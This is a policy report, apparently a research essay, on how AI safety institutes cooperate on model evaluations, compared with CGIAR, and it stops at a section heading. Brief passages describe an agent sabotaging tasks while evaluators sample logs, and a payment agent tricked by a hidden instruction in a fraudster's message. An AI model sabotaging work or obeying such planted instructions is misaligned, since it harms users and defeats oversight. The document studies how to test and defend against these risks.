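The guidance mainly standardises what evaluators should decide in advance, check and write down, rather than fixing particular settings such as a time limit or level of randomness. Evaluators should first define the purpose of the test and the exact ability it is meant to measure. They should then record the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the settings and whether safeguards were on, and keep full logs. They should also repeat each question, report the uncertainty and check automated judges against human reviewers.

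On comparability, NAAIMES separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. The marking should always be the same for every model in a comparison. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. This approach would have allowed the different prompts in the pilot's reading test, provided each team explained its choice.

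Evaluators who adjust their prompts should not do so on the questions they use for the final score. Otherwise the prompts may suit those particular questions and make the model look better than it is. NAAIMES suggests three separate sets:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 questions | Trying things out by hand |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the questions | Improving prompts and settings |
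| Evaluation | 20–30% of the questions | The reported score only |

Reserving questions for tuning makes the reported score less precise. A test with 100 questions would leave about 25 for the reported score, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

NAAIMES also advises evaluators to detect badly hosted models by checking that results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with published scores. This check is too weak to catch an error like Singapore's, because five questions can only produce scores in steps of 20% and would not reveal a fault that lowered a score from 96% to 90%. Reading the logs, which NAAIMES recommends too, would work better.

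The guidance leaves out much of what governments most want to know. It does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. AISI's Zero Energy test is therefore outside its scope, although much of the advice would still apply. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, which was one of the Network's original four areas of work. AISI says members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents.

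### Has the Network become nominal?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says that American withdrawal from joint testing has made the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal", and some evidence supports this. The United States helped to lead the pilot and contributed to the analysis of the cyber tests in the language exercise, but was absent from the agent exercise. The first three exercises appeared within eight months of one another, but Adan and colleagues had found no fourth by October 2026, 15 months after the third.

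The agent exercise was the Network's largest, even without the United States. It also used American work, since the British, Australian and EU testers ran a version of Cybench that CAISI, the American institute, had built. CAISI still did some joint testing and studied Kimi K3 with the British institute, though it was now working with one partner instead of the whole group.

The United States also remained active in the Network's other work. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025. NIST (2026) said the early consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The July 2026 guidance lists the United States as a member and repeatedly refers readers to a NIST draft for details.

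"Nominal" is therefore a fair description of the Network's joint testing since July 2025, but not of its work as a whole. Its members have moved from testing models together to writing advice on how to test them, and the United States has strongly influenced that advice.

### Has anyone used the results?

There is no clear public example of a government decision, a formal standard or a change to a company's model that cites one of the joint tests. The nearest is a July 2026 brief for AI developers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, titled *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The brief cites the language exercise's findings on automated judges and weak protection against jailbreaking, and advises developers to validate these judges separately in each language. It does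 not report that any company has changed its practice as a result.

Governments have described the benefits of joint testing in general terms. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the aim is to measure AI's abilities and risks more accurately (*Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). For the language exercise, Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including its national science agency and a university. The department does not link the researchers' work to any particular decision.

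It is unclear whether even the Network's own guidance drew on the joint tests. Its advice on settings, logs and human checks closely matches their lessons, and NAAIMES says it developed the document from members' work. But none of the 27 works in the document's bibliography is a report on a joint test.

The members did not design the exercises to inform decisions about particular models. They warned that the language exercise did not show whether any system was safe to release. They also concealed which model received which score, so a ministry choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 could not have used the results.

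## Where does the comparison with CGIAR fail?

CGIAR's breeders grew their new rice and wheat in their own fields and shared the seed. The AI safety institutes depend on developers for access to the newest commercial models before release, because only the developers have them. For their first joint test, the institutes chose a model that anyone could download.

CGIAR also had few secrets, worked on problems that took years, and served governments that were not competing to breed the best rice. Some, but not all, of the lessons from its history depend on these conditions.

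### Access by agreement and access by law

Ministers set up the British institute without legislation, so it cannot demand access to unreleased models and needs developers to agree. Eight large developers promised at the 2023 summit to let the institute check their models before launch, but The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported in 2024 that it had since had trouble getting access.

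This weakness became obvious in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

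On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was then able to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

In the United States, developers also give access voluntarily. CAISI has agreements with major developers to test their models for security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

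In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for another voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Next Web reported that a draft had proposed a compulsory 90-day review. The final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

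Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

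Only the EU has a clear legal power to demand access to models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can require access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission may not be able to use this power to test a model before release. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what this means in practice.

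| | Basis of access | What the institute can do if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Agreement with the company | Test the public version after release, or ask ministers to put pressure on the company |
| US | Agreement with the company, and a voluntary federal framework | The same, though the White House has more influence over American companies |
| EU | The AI Act for models on the market, and a code of practice | Ask the Commission to demand access and, if necessary, impose a fine |

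McCalla's condition of a secure research platform still applies, but core funding alone cannot meet it. AISI is among the best-funded institutes, yet it lost some of its access because of a request from another government.

When the United States withdrew from CGIAR, other governments' money kept it going. An institute has no similar protection if most of the models it needs to test come from a few companies in one country.

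### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported placing outside evaluators in their companies. Evaluators had mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. The risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and an outsider cannot check those by sending the model questions.

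On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a public letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write. The company does not own them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can report where they disagree.
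- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or trade secrets.
- The company does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is safe if they reach one.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's senior staff who do similar work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

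*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that assessments start at once with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

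*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the main reservation in its title. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks and sabotage 100 of them. If an evaluator can open every log but has time to read only 1,000, chosen at random, the chance of finding even one case of sabotage is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 30,000 logs. "We had full access and found nothing" is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator also says how much of the material it examined, and how.

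OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, which was the same access as employees. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a set of voluntary promises that six companies had signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord includes independent audits, but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

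A public institute would meet some of the five conditions more easily than a private evaluator, since it does not need the company's fees, but others would be harder to meet. AISI answers to a minister, who might want to keep a finding secret for longer than the letter's signatories would accept. A company might also hesitate to give a foreign government's staff the same access as its own senior employees.

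As long as embedding is voluntary, companies can choose whom they admit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. A company that decides which systems an evaluator may examine chooses the topic, as a CGIAR donor does with earmarked money, even if it never asks for a change to the report.

### What can institutes tell one another?

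CGIAR could publish most of its research because few people could do harm with a better variety of wheat. But a full account of how GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company could help real attackers, and OpenAI's competitors might also learn something about the model from it.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed that the two institutes share information useful to other members of the Network unless it includes a company's secrets or could, if leaked, help someone build more powerful systems or threaten national security. They would keep such information from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases individually.

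| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, unfinished research, forecasts, test results after a model's release |
| Withhold by default | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' trade secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

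The Canadian institute leans further towards openness. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the ministry that houses the institute, argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. It argues that they should withhold techniques for defeating a model's safeguards, test questions that developers might use in training, and dangerous material such as questions about making weapons.

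How much institutes withhold should depend on the audience. For Zero Energy, AISI could publish the success rates and settings, give other institutes the logs, and tell OpenAI whatever it needed to improve its safeguards. AISI would keep the range private so that no developer could train a model on it.

The two proposals differ most over sharing sensitive methods. The Canadian institute lists the Network's members among the trustworthy organisations that could receive details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share such details, because every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Thurnherr's approach suits the British and American institutes, which have the most information to lose, while wider sharing suits Canada, which ran no models in the three joint tests and would learn a lot from other members' results.

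Thurnherr's caution also depends on the institutes' lack of legal powers. A company that thinks AISI has been careless with its secrets can stop cooperating. Thurnherr accepts that good relations with companies may matter less if institutes can compel them to provide information. By this reasoning, the EU's AI Office can risk losing companies' goodwill more readily than AISI can, though it would still have to protect their trade secrets.

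Evaluators also have information they need to keep secret. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that any external testing has to protect both sides, because a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions. The Canadian institute recommends withholding a large part of a test set and comparing scores on the published and unpublished parts. If a model gets 90% on the published questions and 70% on equally hard unpublished ones, it has probably trained on the published ones.

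But secrecy makes it harder for other institutes to check a test. For datasets too dangerous to publish, the Canadian institute suggests describing how the evaluator created and checked the questions, and perhaps adding invented examples. This would let another institute spot a badly designed test, but not a wrong answer in the scoring key.

The institutes can therefore follow CGIAR's example with their tools and standards, but only partly with their results. In most cases they can still publish the reasons for a decision, as CGIAR did when it divided its money in 2025. For example, an institute can explain why it tested for a particular danger without explaining how to cause it.

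### The pace of AI and the pace of testing

IRRI took six years to release its first semi-dwarf rice, but farmers can grow a good variety for years, so slow research could still be worthwhile. A test result for an AI model becomes less useful once the developer replaces the model, which may happen within months.

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly AI's abilities can change. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people had done for pay, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, an average gain of about three percentage points a month.

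The Network published its second joint test three months after the first, and its third five months after the second. If the best score on the index rose by three points a month, it would rise by about 15 points in five months. Publication dates are only a rough guide to how long a joint test takes, because members may start one before they finish another. The index measures paid work, not the dangers that institutes test for. Still, if a joint test takes several months, its results may describe models that developers have already surpassed.

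Agreeing on methods has taken even longer. The members first met in November 2024 and finished their first guidance document 20 months later, and it does not yet cover agents.

Running a test can be much faster than preparing one. AISI and its partner spent five months building the Zero Energy range, but 12 runs at the median length for GPT-6.2 Astra would take about eight days one after another, and less if AISI ran several at once. An institute with 30 days' access to a model could easily complete these runs if it had already built the range. It would also need staff who knew how to use the range and, for a joint test, a protocol that the other members had already accepted.

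CGIAR's lesson about core funding is even more important for AI institutes, because a breeder who waits a year for a grant may start a trial one season late, while an evaluator may miss the chance to test a model.

CGIAR's decision-making is a worse guide. More than three years passed between its funders' endorsement of One CGIAR and the first signatures on the integration agreement. An AI network that took this long would risk making rules for models that nobody used any more. Some of its work would last, since advice to keep full logs and check automated judges applies to new models too.

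### Cooperation between competitors

The Network's members, like CGIAR's donors, have conflicting commercial interests. Canada refused to support rice research in 1969 because it had wheat to sell, and the Network's members have AI industries to promote. But a better rice variety did not give one donor a military advantage over another, while some of the Network's tests concern cyberattacks, a subject on which governments may keep secrets even from allies.

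Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. They judged that agreeing on protocols and researching ways to verify claims would be easier than sharing infrastructure or evaluating models together. Verification here means checking what someone says about an AI system, such as how much computing power it took to train. For three of the areas, their reasons were broadly as follows:

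| Risk | Protocols | Verification | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable everywhere | Low, because protocols mostly record existing knowledge | Low in most cases | Low, though developers may work towards a difficult test |
| Helping a rival catch up | Minimal if everyone already has the knowledge | Avoidable if the parties only check known facts | Higher for methods that bring out a model's best performance |
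| Revealing other secrets | Avoidable on most subjects | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's equipment or security | High for cyberattacks, low for false or biased answers |
| Giving a rival a chance to do harm | Little direct risk, but states may push standards that favour them | A rival could hide a flaw in the checking tools | Low for a shared set of questions, higher if a rival gets access to models and computers |

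To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators need techniques such as telling it to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' answers on many tasks. But a rival that learns a new technique can use it to make its own models more useful. A test that measures a dangerous ability also shows a rival how close it is to achieving that ability.

These are reasoned judgements, not measurements of what happened when countries cooperated. Bucknall and colleagues mainly compared the risks of cooperation and did not try to work out where it would bring the greatest benefits. They do not advise rivals to avoid joint evaluations. Some evaluations, such as tests for biased content or of answers in different languages, need not reveal much about national security.

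Most of their argument concerns enemies or near-enemies, and China is not a member of the Network. But allies can have some of the same worries, as the White House showed in September 2026 with its request about British access to American models. The Network's record also fits the analysis, since its members agreed on written guidance in 2026, a year after their last published joint test. This is weak evidence, because guidance also takes less work to produce than a test. The British and American institutes kept testing together, but they chose Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so neither had to expose one of its own country's products.

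CGIAR has had difficulty coordinating independent centres, and a network of governments is likely to have the same problem, since governments have stronger reasons to refuse to cooperate. McCalla's remedy of paying members to cooperate is also less likely to work. A centre may well give up its own offices or board for more core funding, but a government is unlikely to reveal what it knows about cyberattacks for a share of a research budget.

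An institute may share safety work with a rival country if doing so makes its own country safer. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. An accidental explosion could have harmed both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Rival members of a network would have a similar reason to cooperate on a test that detects a danger to every member without revealing how to create it.

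## Which designs would produce coherent, usable evaluations?

Governments could organise their work on AI evaluations in at least five ways:

- a voluntary forum, in which members write guidance together and join tests if they wish
- a lead institute for each risk, which designs and runs the main tests on that subject
- a hub with a pooled fund, which pays members to carry out tests
- a national hub, which coordinates laboratories that already exist in one country
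- a central international laboratory, with its own staff and computers

They could also combine these designs. Canada's national hub, for instance, belongs to an international forum.

### Forums and lead institutes

In 2024 CSIS recommended that the Network, a voluntary forum, concentrate on a few projects, meet about every six months and eventually give more of the work to the most capable institutes. CSIS, whose report Microsoft funded, warned that deciding by consensus makes collective action difficult. It wanted members that contribute more money, staff and expertise to have a greater say, and expected this to put the American and British institutes in charge.

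Such a rule would reward members for contributing. But it would also give great influence to the United States, whose companies build many of the models the Network needs to test and whose institute has a mandate to defend those companies' interests. Members that contribute could instead earn the right to lead a project, but not to overrule another member's findings.

A forum can usually survive losing a member. The Network, for example, held its largest joint test without the United States. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), a paper from the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, calls the Network "only as durable as its most fragile node". This overstates the risk to a forum but is more apt for lead institutes, because if only one institute can test for a particular danger, everyone loses the test when that institute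 withdraws.

The Network has already used lead institutes. Singapore led its tests on fraud, and the UK led those on cyberattacks. Canada and Australia jointly lead its research on AI-generated content such as deepfakes, according to *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for Canada's AI minister from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. A lead institute can test models for other members without sharing dangerous material with them. It can also spread the cost of a facility such as a cyber range over many tests.

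*Safer together*, an article by the non-profit The Future Society published on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends specialisation because institutes compete for scarce staff. But it warns that "political shifts or diplomatic tensions" could stop them from cooperating. Each lead institute therefore needs a deputy with its own copy of the tools and enough practice to take over.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* shows how a lead could help its deputy. The two countries promised to exchange staff and share computing power, and the British institute agreed to share its priority access to a national computing facility for their joint research.

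### A hub with its own money

When the Network began, it had neither a secretariat nor a budget of its own. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed both. The most experienced institutes, probably the British and American ones, would have permanent places in a small secretariat, and one to three other members would rotate. A joint fund would pay for the secretariat and help poorer members take part in working groups. Contributions could be voluntary at first and later follow a formula based on, for example, the size of each country's economy.

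*Safer together* compares three ways to host a secretariat. A rotating secretariat spreads influence between countries, but it loses experience at each handover, and every new host can change the agenda. A secretariat that stays in one country keeps its experience but may favour its host. An international organisation such as the OECD would look more neutral and could collect contributions by formula, but it would probably respond more slowly to new risks. The Network has since moved towards the single-country model by making the UK its coordinator.

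That arrangement works well enough when the coordinator mostly drafts guidance. If AISI also distributed money, it would have to choose between funding its own work and funding its partners. A panel with some independent members could make those decisions, while AISI continued to employ the hub's staff.

Commissioning tests could also recreate one of CGIAR's problems with project funding. If the hub pays only for individual tests, members have to find the money to keep staff and equipment between commissions. The fund should therefore also pay some of the standing costs of the lead institutes and their deputies.

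### National hubs in India, France and Canada

All three countries have built an institute around existing organisations, but they assign the work differently:

| | India | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The government's IndiaAI Mission | A national security secretariat and the directorate for enterprise | The industry ministry |
| Who does the research | Universities, start-ups, research bodies and civil society groups | Four public bodies | The National Research Council, and researchers with grants from CIFAR, a research organisation |
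| How the hub finds them | Open calls for proposals | It works with the four founding bodies | It assigns government projects to the Council and funds researchers' own ideas through CIFAR |

IndiaAI describes its institute as a "hub and spoke" model, in which partners join the hub and take on projects. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says the research will use Indian data and reflect the country's languages and cultures. The hub opened its second call for proposals in December 2024 and received more than 400. A committee chose five, which the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced in October 2025. An open call can find people and ideas the government did not know about, but ten months is too long to wait for an answer about a new AI model.

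France's INESIA opened in January 2025. According to LNE (2025), it brings together the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the digital regulation experts of PEReN, and LNE. LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics, so INESIA can assign a question to people who have done similar work. However, one of its two leading bodies is responsible for security and the other for business, and they may disagree about which question is more urgent.

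Canada's institute separates the government's questions from researchers' questions. By late 2025, the National Research Council had started 13 projects for the government, including work on deepfake detection and autonomous AI agents. Through CIFAR, the institute had funded ten small projects and two longer ones that researchers had proposed. The Logic reported that the longer projects could receive up to $700,000 over two or three years.

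Canada's division of work is the most useful of the three for an evaluation network. A minister can get an urgent question answered without taking over the budget for long-term research, and researchers can spend years on a better method. But a good structure doesn't guarantee that an institute can run tests, and Canada has no recorded model runs in the Network's joint exercises.

National hubs work close to the officials who need their findings. Their staff know the local languages and laws, and can use laboratories with security-cleared personnel. A government can also redirect the hubs easily, as Britain and the United States did in 2025.

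### One central laboratory

A single laboratory could test every model the same way, making its results easy to compare. Supporters of a large international AI institution often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Wallsten describes one proposal for a "CERN for AI" with a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff. A laboratory that only tested models would need far less money and far fewer staff, but governments would still have to agree on where to put it, who would pay and who would control it.

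In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) argues that countries should pool money, computing power and experts to study AI's risks, because no country has enough of them alone. But Frazier concludes that a copy of CERN would probably fail, because CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and AI research is more dispersed than particle physics. Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which periodically brings experts together to agree on the state of the science. Such a panel would cost less, but someone else would have to run the tests it assessed.

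A central laboratory would also have no independent check on its methods, so a mistake in its scoring could mislead every government at once. Its members would have to trust it with secrets about cyberattacks and weapons. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023) proposes a single body that includes both developers and outside evaluators. This might improve access to models and reduce wasted effort, but developers would belong to the organisation that judged their products.

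Wallsten proposes a different kind of central institution, with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. The money would come from an endowment that its funders could not take back. If the institution spent 4% of the endowment each year, it would need about $300 million to start with. It would study how AI companies compete and whether rules change their behaviour. It would not test models, so it would not need companies' permission.

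An endowment would protect an institute's funding from a hostile minister, but it would not give the institute access to a model that a company refused to provide. An endowment therefore suits policy research better than testing. An endowed institute could still help a testing network by examining, from outside, whether governments used the network's findings.

### Comparing the designs

In this table, "(E)" marks judgements that rest on evidence from AI institutes or CGIAR. The others are inferences from how each design would work:

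| | Voluntary forum | Lead for each risk | Hub with pooled fund | National hub | Central laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Weak (E) | Good within each risk | Good if the hub sets the protocol | Good at home, weak abroad | Very good |
| Usefulness for decisions | Weak (E) | Fair | Good if governments choose the questions | Good | Fair |
| Independence from funders and companies | Mixed | Mixed | Poor unless the fund limits earmarking (E) | Weak, because ministers can redirect it (E) | Good if many governments pay |
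| Speed | Slow (E) | Good once the tools exist | Fair | Good, but slow with open calls (E) | Slow to set up |
| Security | Poor for secret material | Good | Fair | Good | One leak could expose everything |
| Fit to local conditions | Good (E) | Fair | Good if the fund pays for local work | Very good | Poor |
| Survival if a major member leaves | Good (E) | Poor without a deputy | Fair (E) | Good, unless its own government withdraws | Poor if the host or main funder leaves |

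Even the judgements marked "(E)" rest on only a few cases, some from crop research. Every judgement about a central laboratory is an inference, because no government has built one for AI evaluations.

The best choice is probably a combination. National hubs would do the testing, with a lead and a deputy for each major risk. A small international hub would use a pooled fund to pay for shared tools, second tests and local work. Members that chose not to contribute could stay in the forum and use its guidance.

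### From a question to a decision

INESIA advises starting from the decision and, according to AISI's summary, running a light test first to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

Suppose Kenya's central bank must decide whether banks may let AI agents make payments without asking customers to confirm each one. A fraudster could send a customer a message with a hidden instruction that tricks the agent into transferring money. The central bank will allow unconfirmed payments only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed.

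This threshold determines how long the test must be. If an agent resists all of *n* independent attacks, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 156 attacks, the number of tasks per language in the Network's agent exercise, the result is 1.9%, so even a perfect score would not satisfy the central bank. Getting below its 1% limit takes 299 attacks, so the institutes plan 300. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward". It is easier once someone has stated the decision the tests will inform and the acceptable risk.

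The hub first checks whether anyone has already answered the question. It then picks Singapore as the lead, for its experience with fraud tests, and Australia as the second tester. Neither may have a financial interest in the developer or the banks. Kenya's institute writes scams in Kiswahili and English that resemble those Kenyan customers receive. It must also approve the scoring rules, and the fund pays for its access to the model, so it has a share of both design and infrastructure authority.

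The three institutes agree on a protocol that fixes the model version, the agent's tools, the time limit and the definition of a successful attack. NAAIMES warns that evaluators who automate scoring may measure whatever is easiest for software to score. In this test, software can reliably check whether simulated money has left an account. But an agent that cannot use its tools will never pay a fraudster, so it would look perfectly safe. The institutes therefore add 100 legitimate payments and report separately how many the agent completes.

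Access is fairly simple because the agent is already on sale, although the developer must keep the same version available throughout the test. Access to an unreleased model would be harder to arrange. Adan, Guest and Araujo advise against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, partly because the information is sensitive and companies may prefer to deal with institutes individually. The lead could test such a model under its own agreement and let someone from the second institute read the logs at its offices. This would be a weaker check than a separate test.

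The light test consists of 20 attacks. If the true success rate were 1%, two or more attacks would succeed in less than 2% of such tests, so two successes would be enough for the central bank to require confirmation. If the agent resists all 20, the institutes go on to the full test, because that result would occur more than half the time even if the true rate were 3%.

Singapore and Australia each run 300 attacks. They prepare their attacks separately, so that a weakness in one set does not affect both results:

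| | Successful attacks | Success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 9 | 3% | 1.9 points |
| Australia | 24 | 8% | 3.1 points |

The two results differ by 5 points. The expected margin for that difference is √(1.9² + 3.1²), or 3.6 points, so the E score is about 1.4, and chance can't easily explain the disagreement. Australia's scams may have been more persuasive. The institutes should look for the reason, but the central bank doesn't have to wait for it. If the true rate were only 1%, even Singapore's lower result would occur less than 1% of the time. Both tests therefore support requiring customers to confirm payments.

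The disagreement would matter more if Singapore had found no successful attacks and Australia had found eight, because only Singapore's result would meet the central bank's standard. The hub would pay for the institutes to examine the logs and, if necessary, for a third test. The central bank would keep the confirmation rule until they had an explanation for the difference.

If Australia believes that Singapore's attacks were too easy, it can say so in its own section of the report, which neither the lead nor the hub can remove. The public version gives the results, the margins of error and the settings. As ISED recommends for any evaluation, it also discloses the evaluators' relationship with the developer. The exact attacks go only to the developer and other trusted institutes.

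The central bank then publishes its decision and explains how it used the findings. It may also consider factors the test didn't measure, such as whether banks would refund victims. When the developer changes the model, the institutes repeat at least part of the test. The AI Security Institute considers repeat evaluations essential for tracking how a system's capabilities and safeguards change.

The whole process might take 12 weeks:

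| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The central bank states its decision and threshold, and the hub chooses the testers |
| 2 | The institutes agree on the protocol and run 20 trial attacks |
| 3–5 | The institutes write and check the full set of tasks |
| 6 | Singapore and Australia run the test |
| 7 | Staff check the scores and investigate disagreements |
| 8 | The central bank and the developer receive the findings |
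| 10 | The institutes publish the report, including any dissent |
| 12 | The central bank announces its decision |

This timetable assumes that the hub already has a fund, standard contracts and a simulated payment system. If the institutes had to build the payment system first, they might need several more months. If a developer offered an unreleased model for 30 days, this sequence would not fit, so the lead would need to have its tasks ready and do some of the checking afterwards.

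### A budget of 100 units

The fund could divide an annual budget of 100 units as follows:

| Item | Units | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Common tools | 25 | Software, simulated systems, shared tasks and their upkeep |
| Lead tests | 30 | Ten tests at 3 units each |
| Replication | 20 | Four full second tests at 3.5 units each, and six reviews of logs at 1 unit each |
| Local work | 15 | Local tasks, translation, human checks, and model access for members that need it |
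| Hub | 10 | Planning, contracts, audits and publication |

If a unit were $100,000, the fund would need $10 million a year, or an average of $1 million from each of the Network's ten members. CSIS found in 2024 that most of the institutes it had figures for had annual budgets of around $10 million, while the British institute had about $65 million. Equal contributions would therefore cost most of these institutes about a tenth of their budgets, and poorer members could pay less.

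These shares are a matter of judgement. The fund spends two-thirds as much on replication as on lead tests because governments may base expensive decisions on the results. A network that only ranked models could spend less on replication. Common tools get a quarter of the money because ten tests can use the same software and simulated systems, and someone has to maintain them between tests.

### Rules against known failures

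CGIAR's history suggests six rules for such a fund:

| Failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Funders' choices gradually change the agenda | Earmarked money may make up no more than 20% of the fund |
| Projects use up core funding | Each earmarked grant pays its full share of common costs |
| Institutes lose staff when a grant ends | Members commit money for three years and give a year's notice before leaving |
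| Old programmes continue while new ones accumulate | Each programme ends after three years unless the members vote to renew it |
| Older work shrinks without an open decision | Every two years, the hub publishes a review of what it will start, continue and stop, with its reasons |
| A member keeps a role it no longer performs well | After an independent review, members can give the role to the deputy |

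If earmarked money were limited to 20% of the total, a fund with 100 units of untied money could accept up to 25 earmarked units, for a total of 125. The hub would have to refuse any further earmarked money, which would be hard when budgets were falling. But a target would probably not be enough, because CGIAR set only targets for pooled funding and missed them by a wide margin.

An extra test costs much more than the 3 units spent on the lead test. With full overhead included, the fund spends 100 units to produce ten checked tests, or 10 units per test. One more test would not require a new hub or new software, but the lead test, an average amount of replication and local work would still cost 6.5 units. If the funder paid only 3, the hub would have to cut other work or publish an unchecked result.

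Money and credits from AI companies need a stricter rule. Companies could contribute to common tools, but not to tests of their own models. Adan, Guest and Araujo would similarly limit companies to being observers who could advise some working groups but have no formal part in decisions.

Governments may not keep multi-year funding promises, and some legislatures approve money one year at a time. The fund could limit the loss from any one member leaving by capping each member's contribution at a quarter of its untied money. If a member that paid 25 units left without notice, the fund would still have 75. After spending 35 on tools and the hub, it could pay for about six of its ten tests.

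Programmes would end unless members voted to renew them, because a programme that needs a vote to end can easily continue by default. Adan, Guest and Araujo also proposed temporary project groups, so that members could try working together without committing permanently. Some tests, such as those for cyberattacks, would probably need several renewals.

Reassigning a member's role should be easier than closing one of CGIAR's centres, because the institute would stay open and keep working for its own government. If a lead repeatedly missed deadlines or could not explain its errors, the other members could, by a two-thirds vote, give its role and the funding for it to the deputy.

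Wallsten also suggests that the founders of the proposed policy institute should redesign or abandon it if its research has not clearly informed a single decision after five years. A testing fund could adopt the same rule. A government would then have to name a decision that a test informed and explain what the test contributed, rather than just say that it found the results useful.

### The case for staying loose

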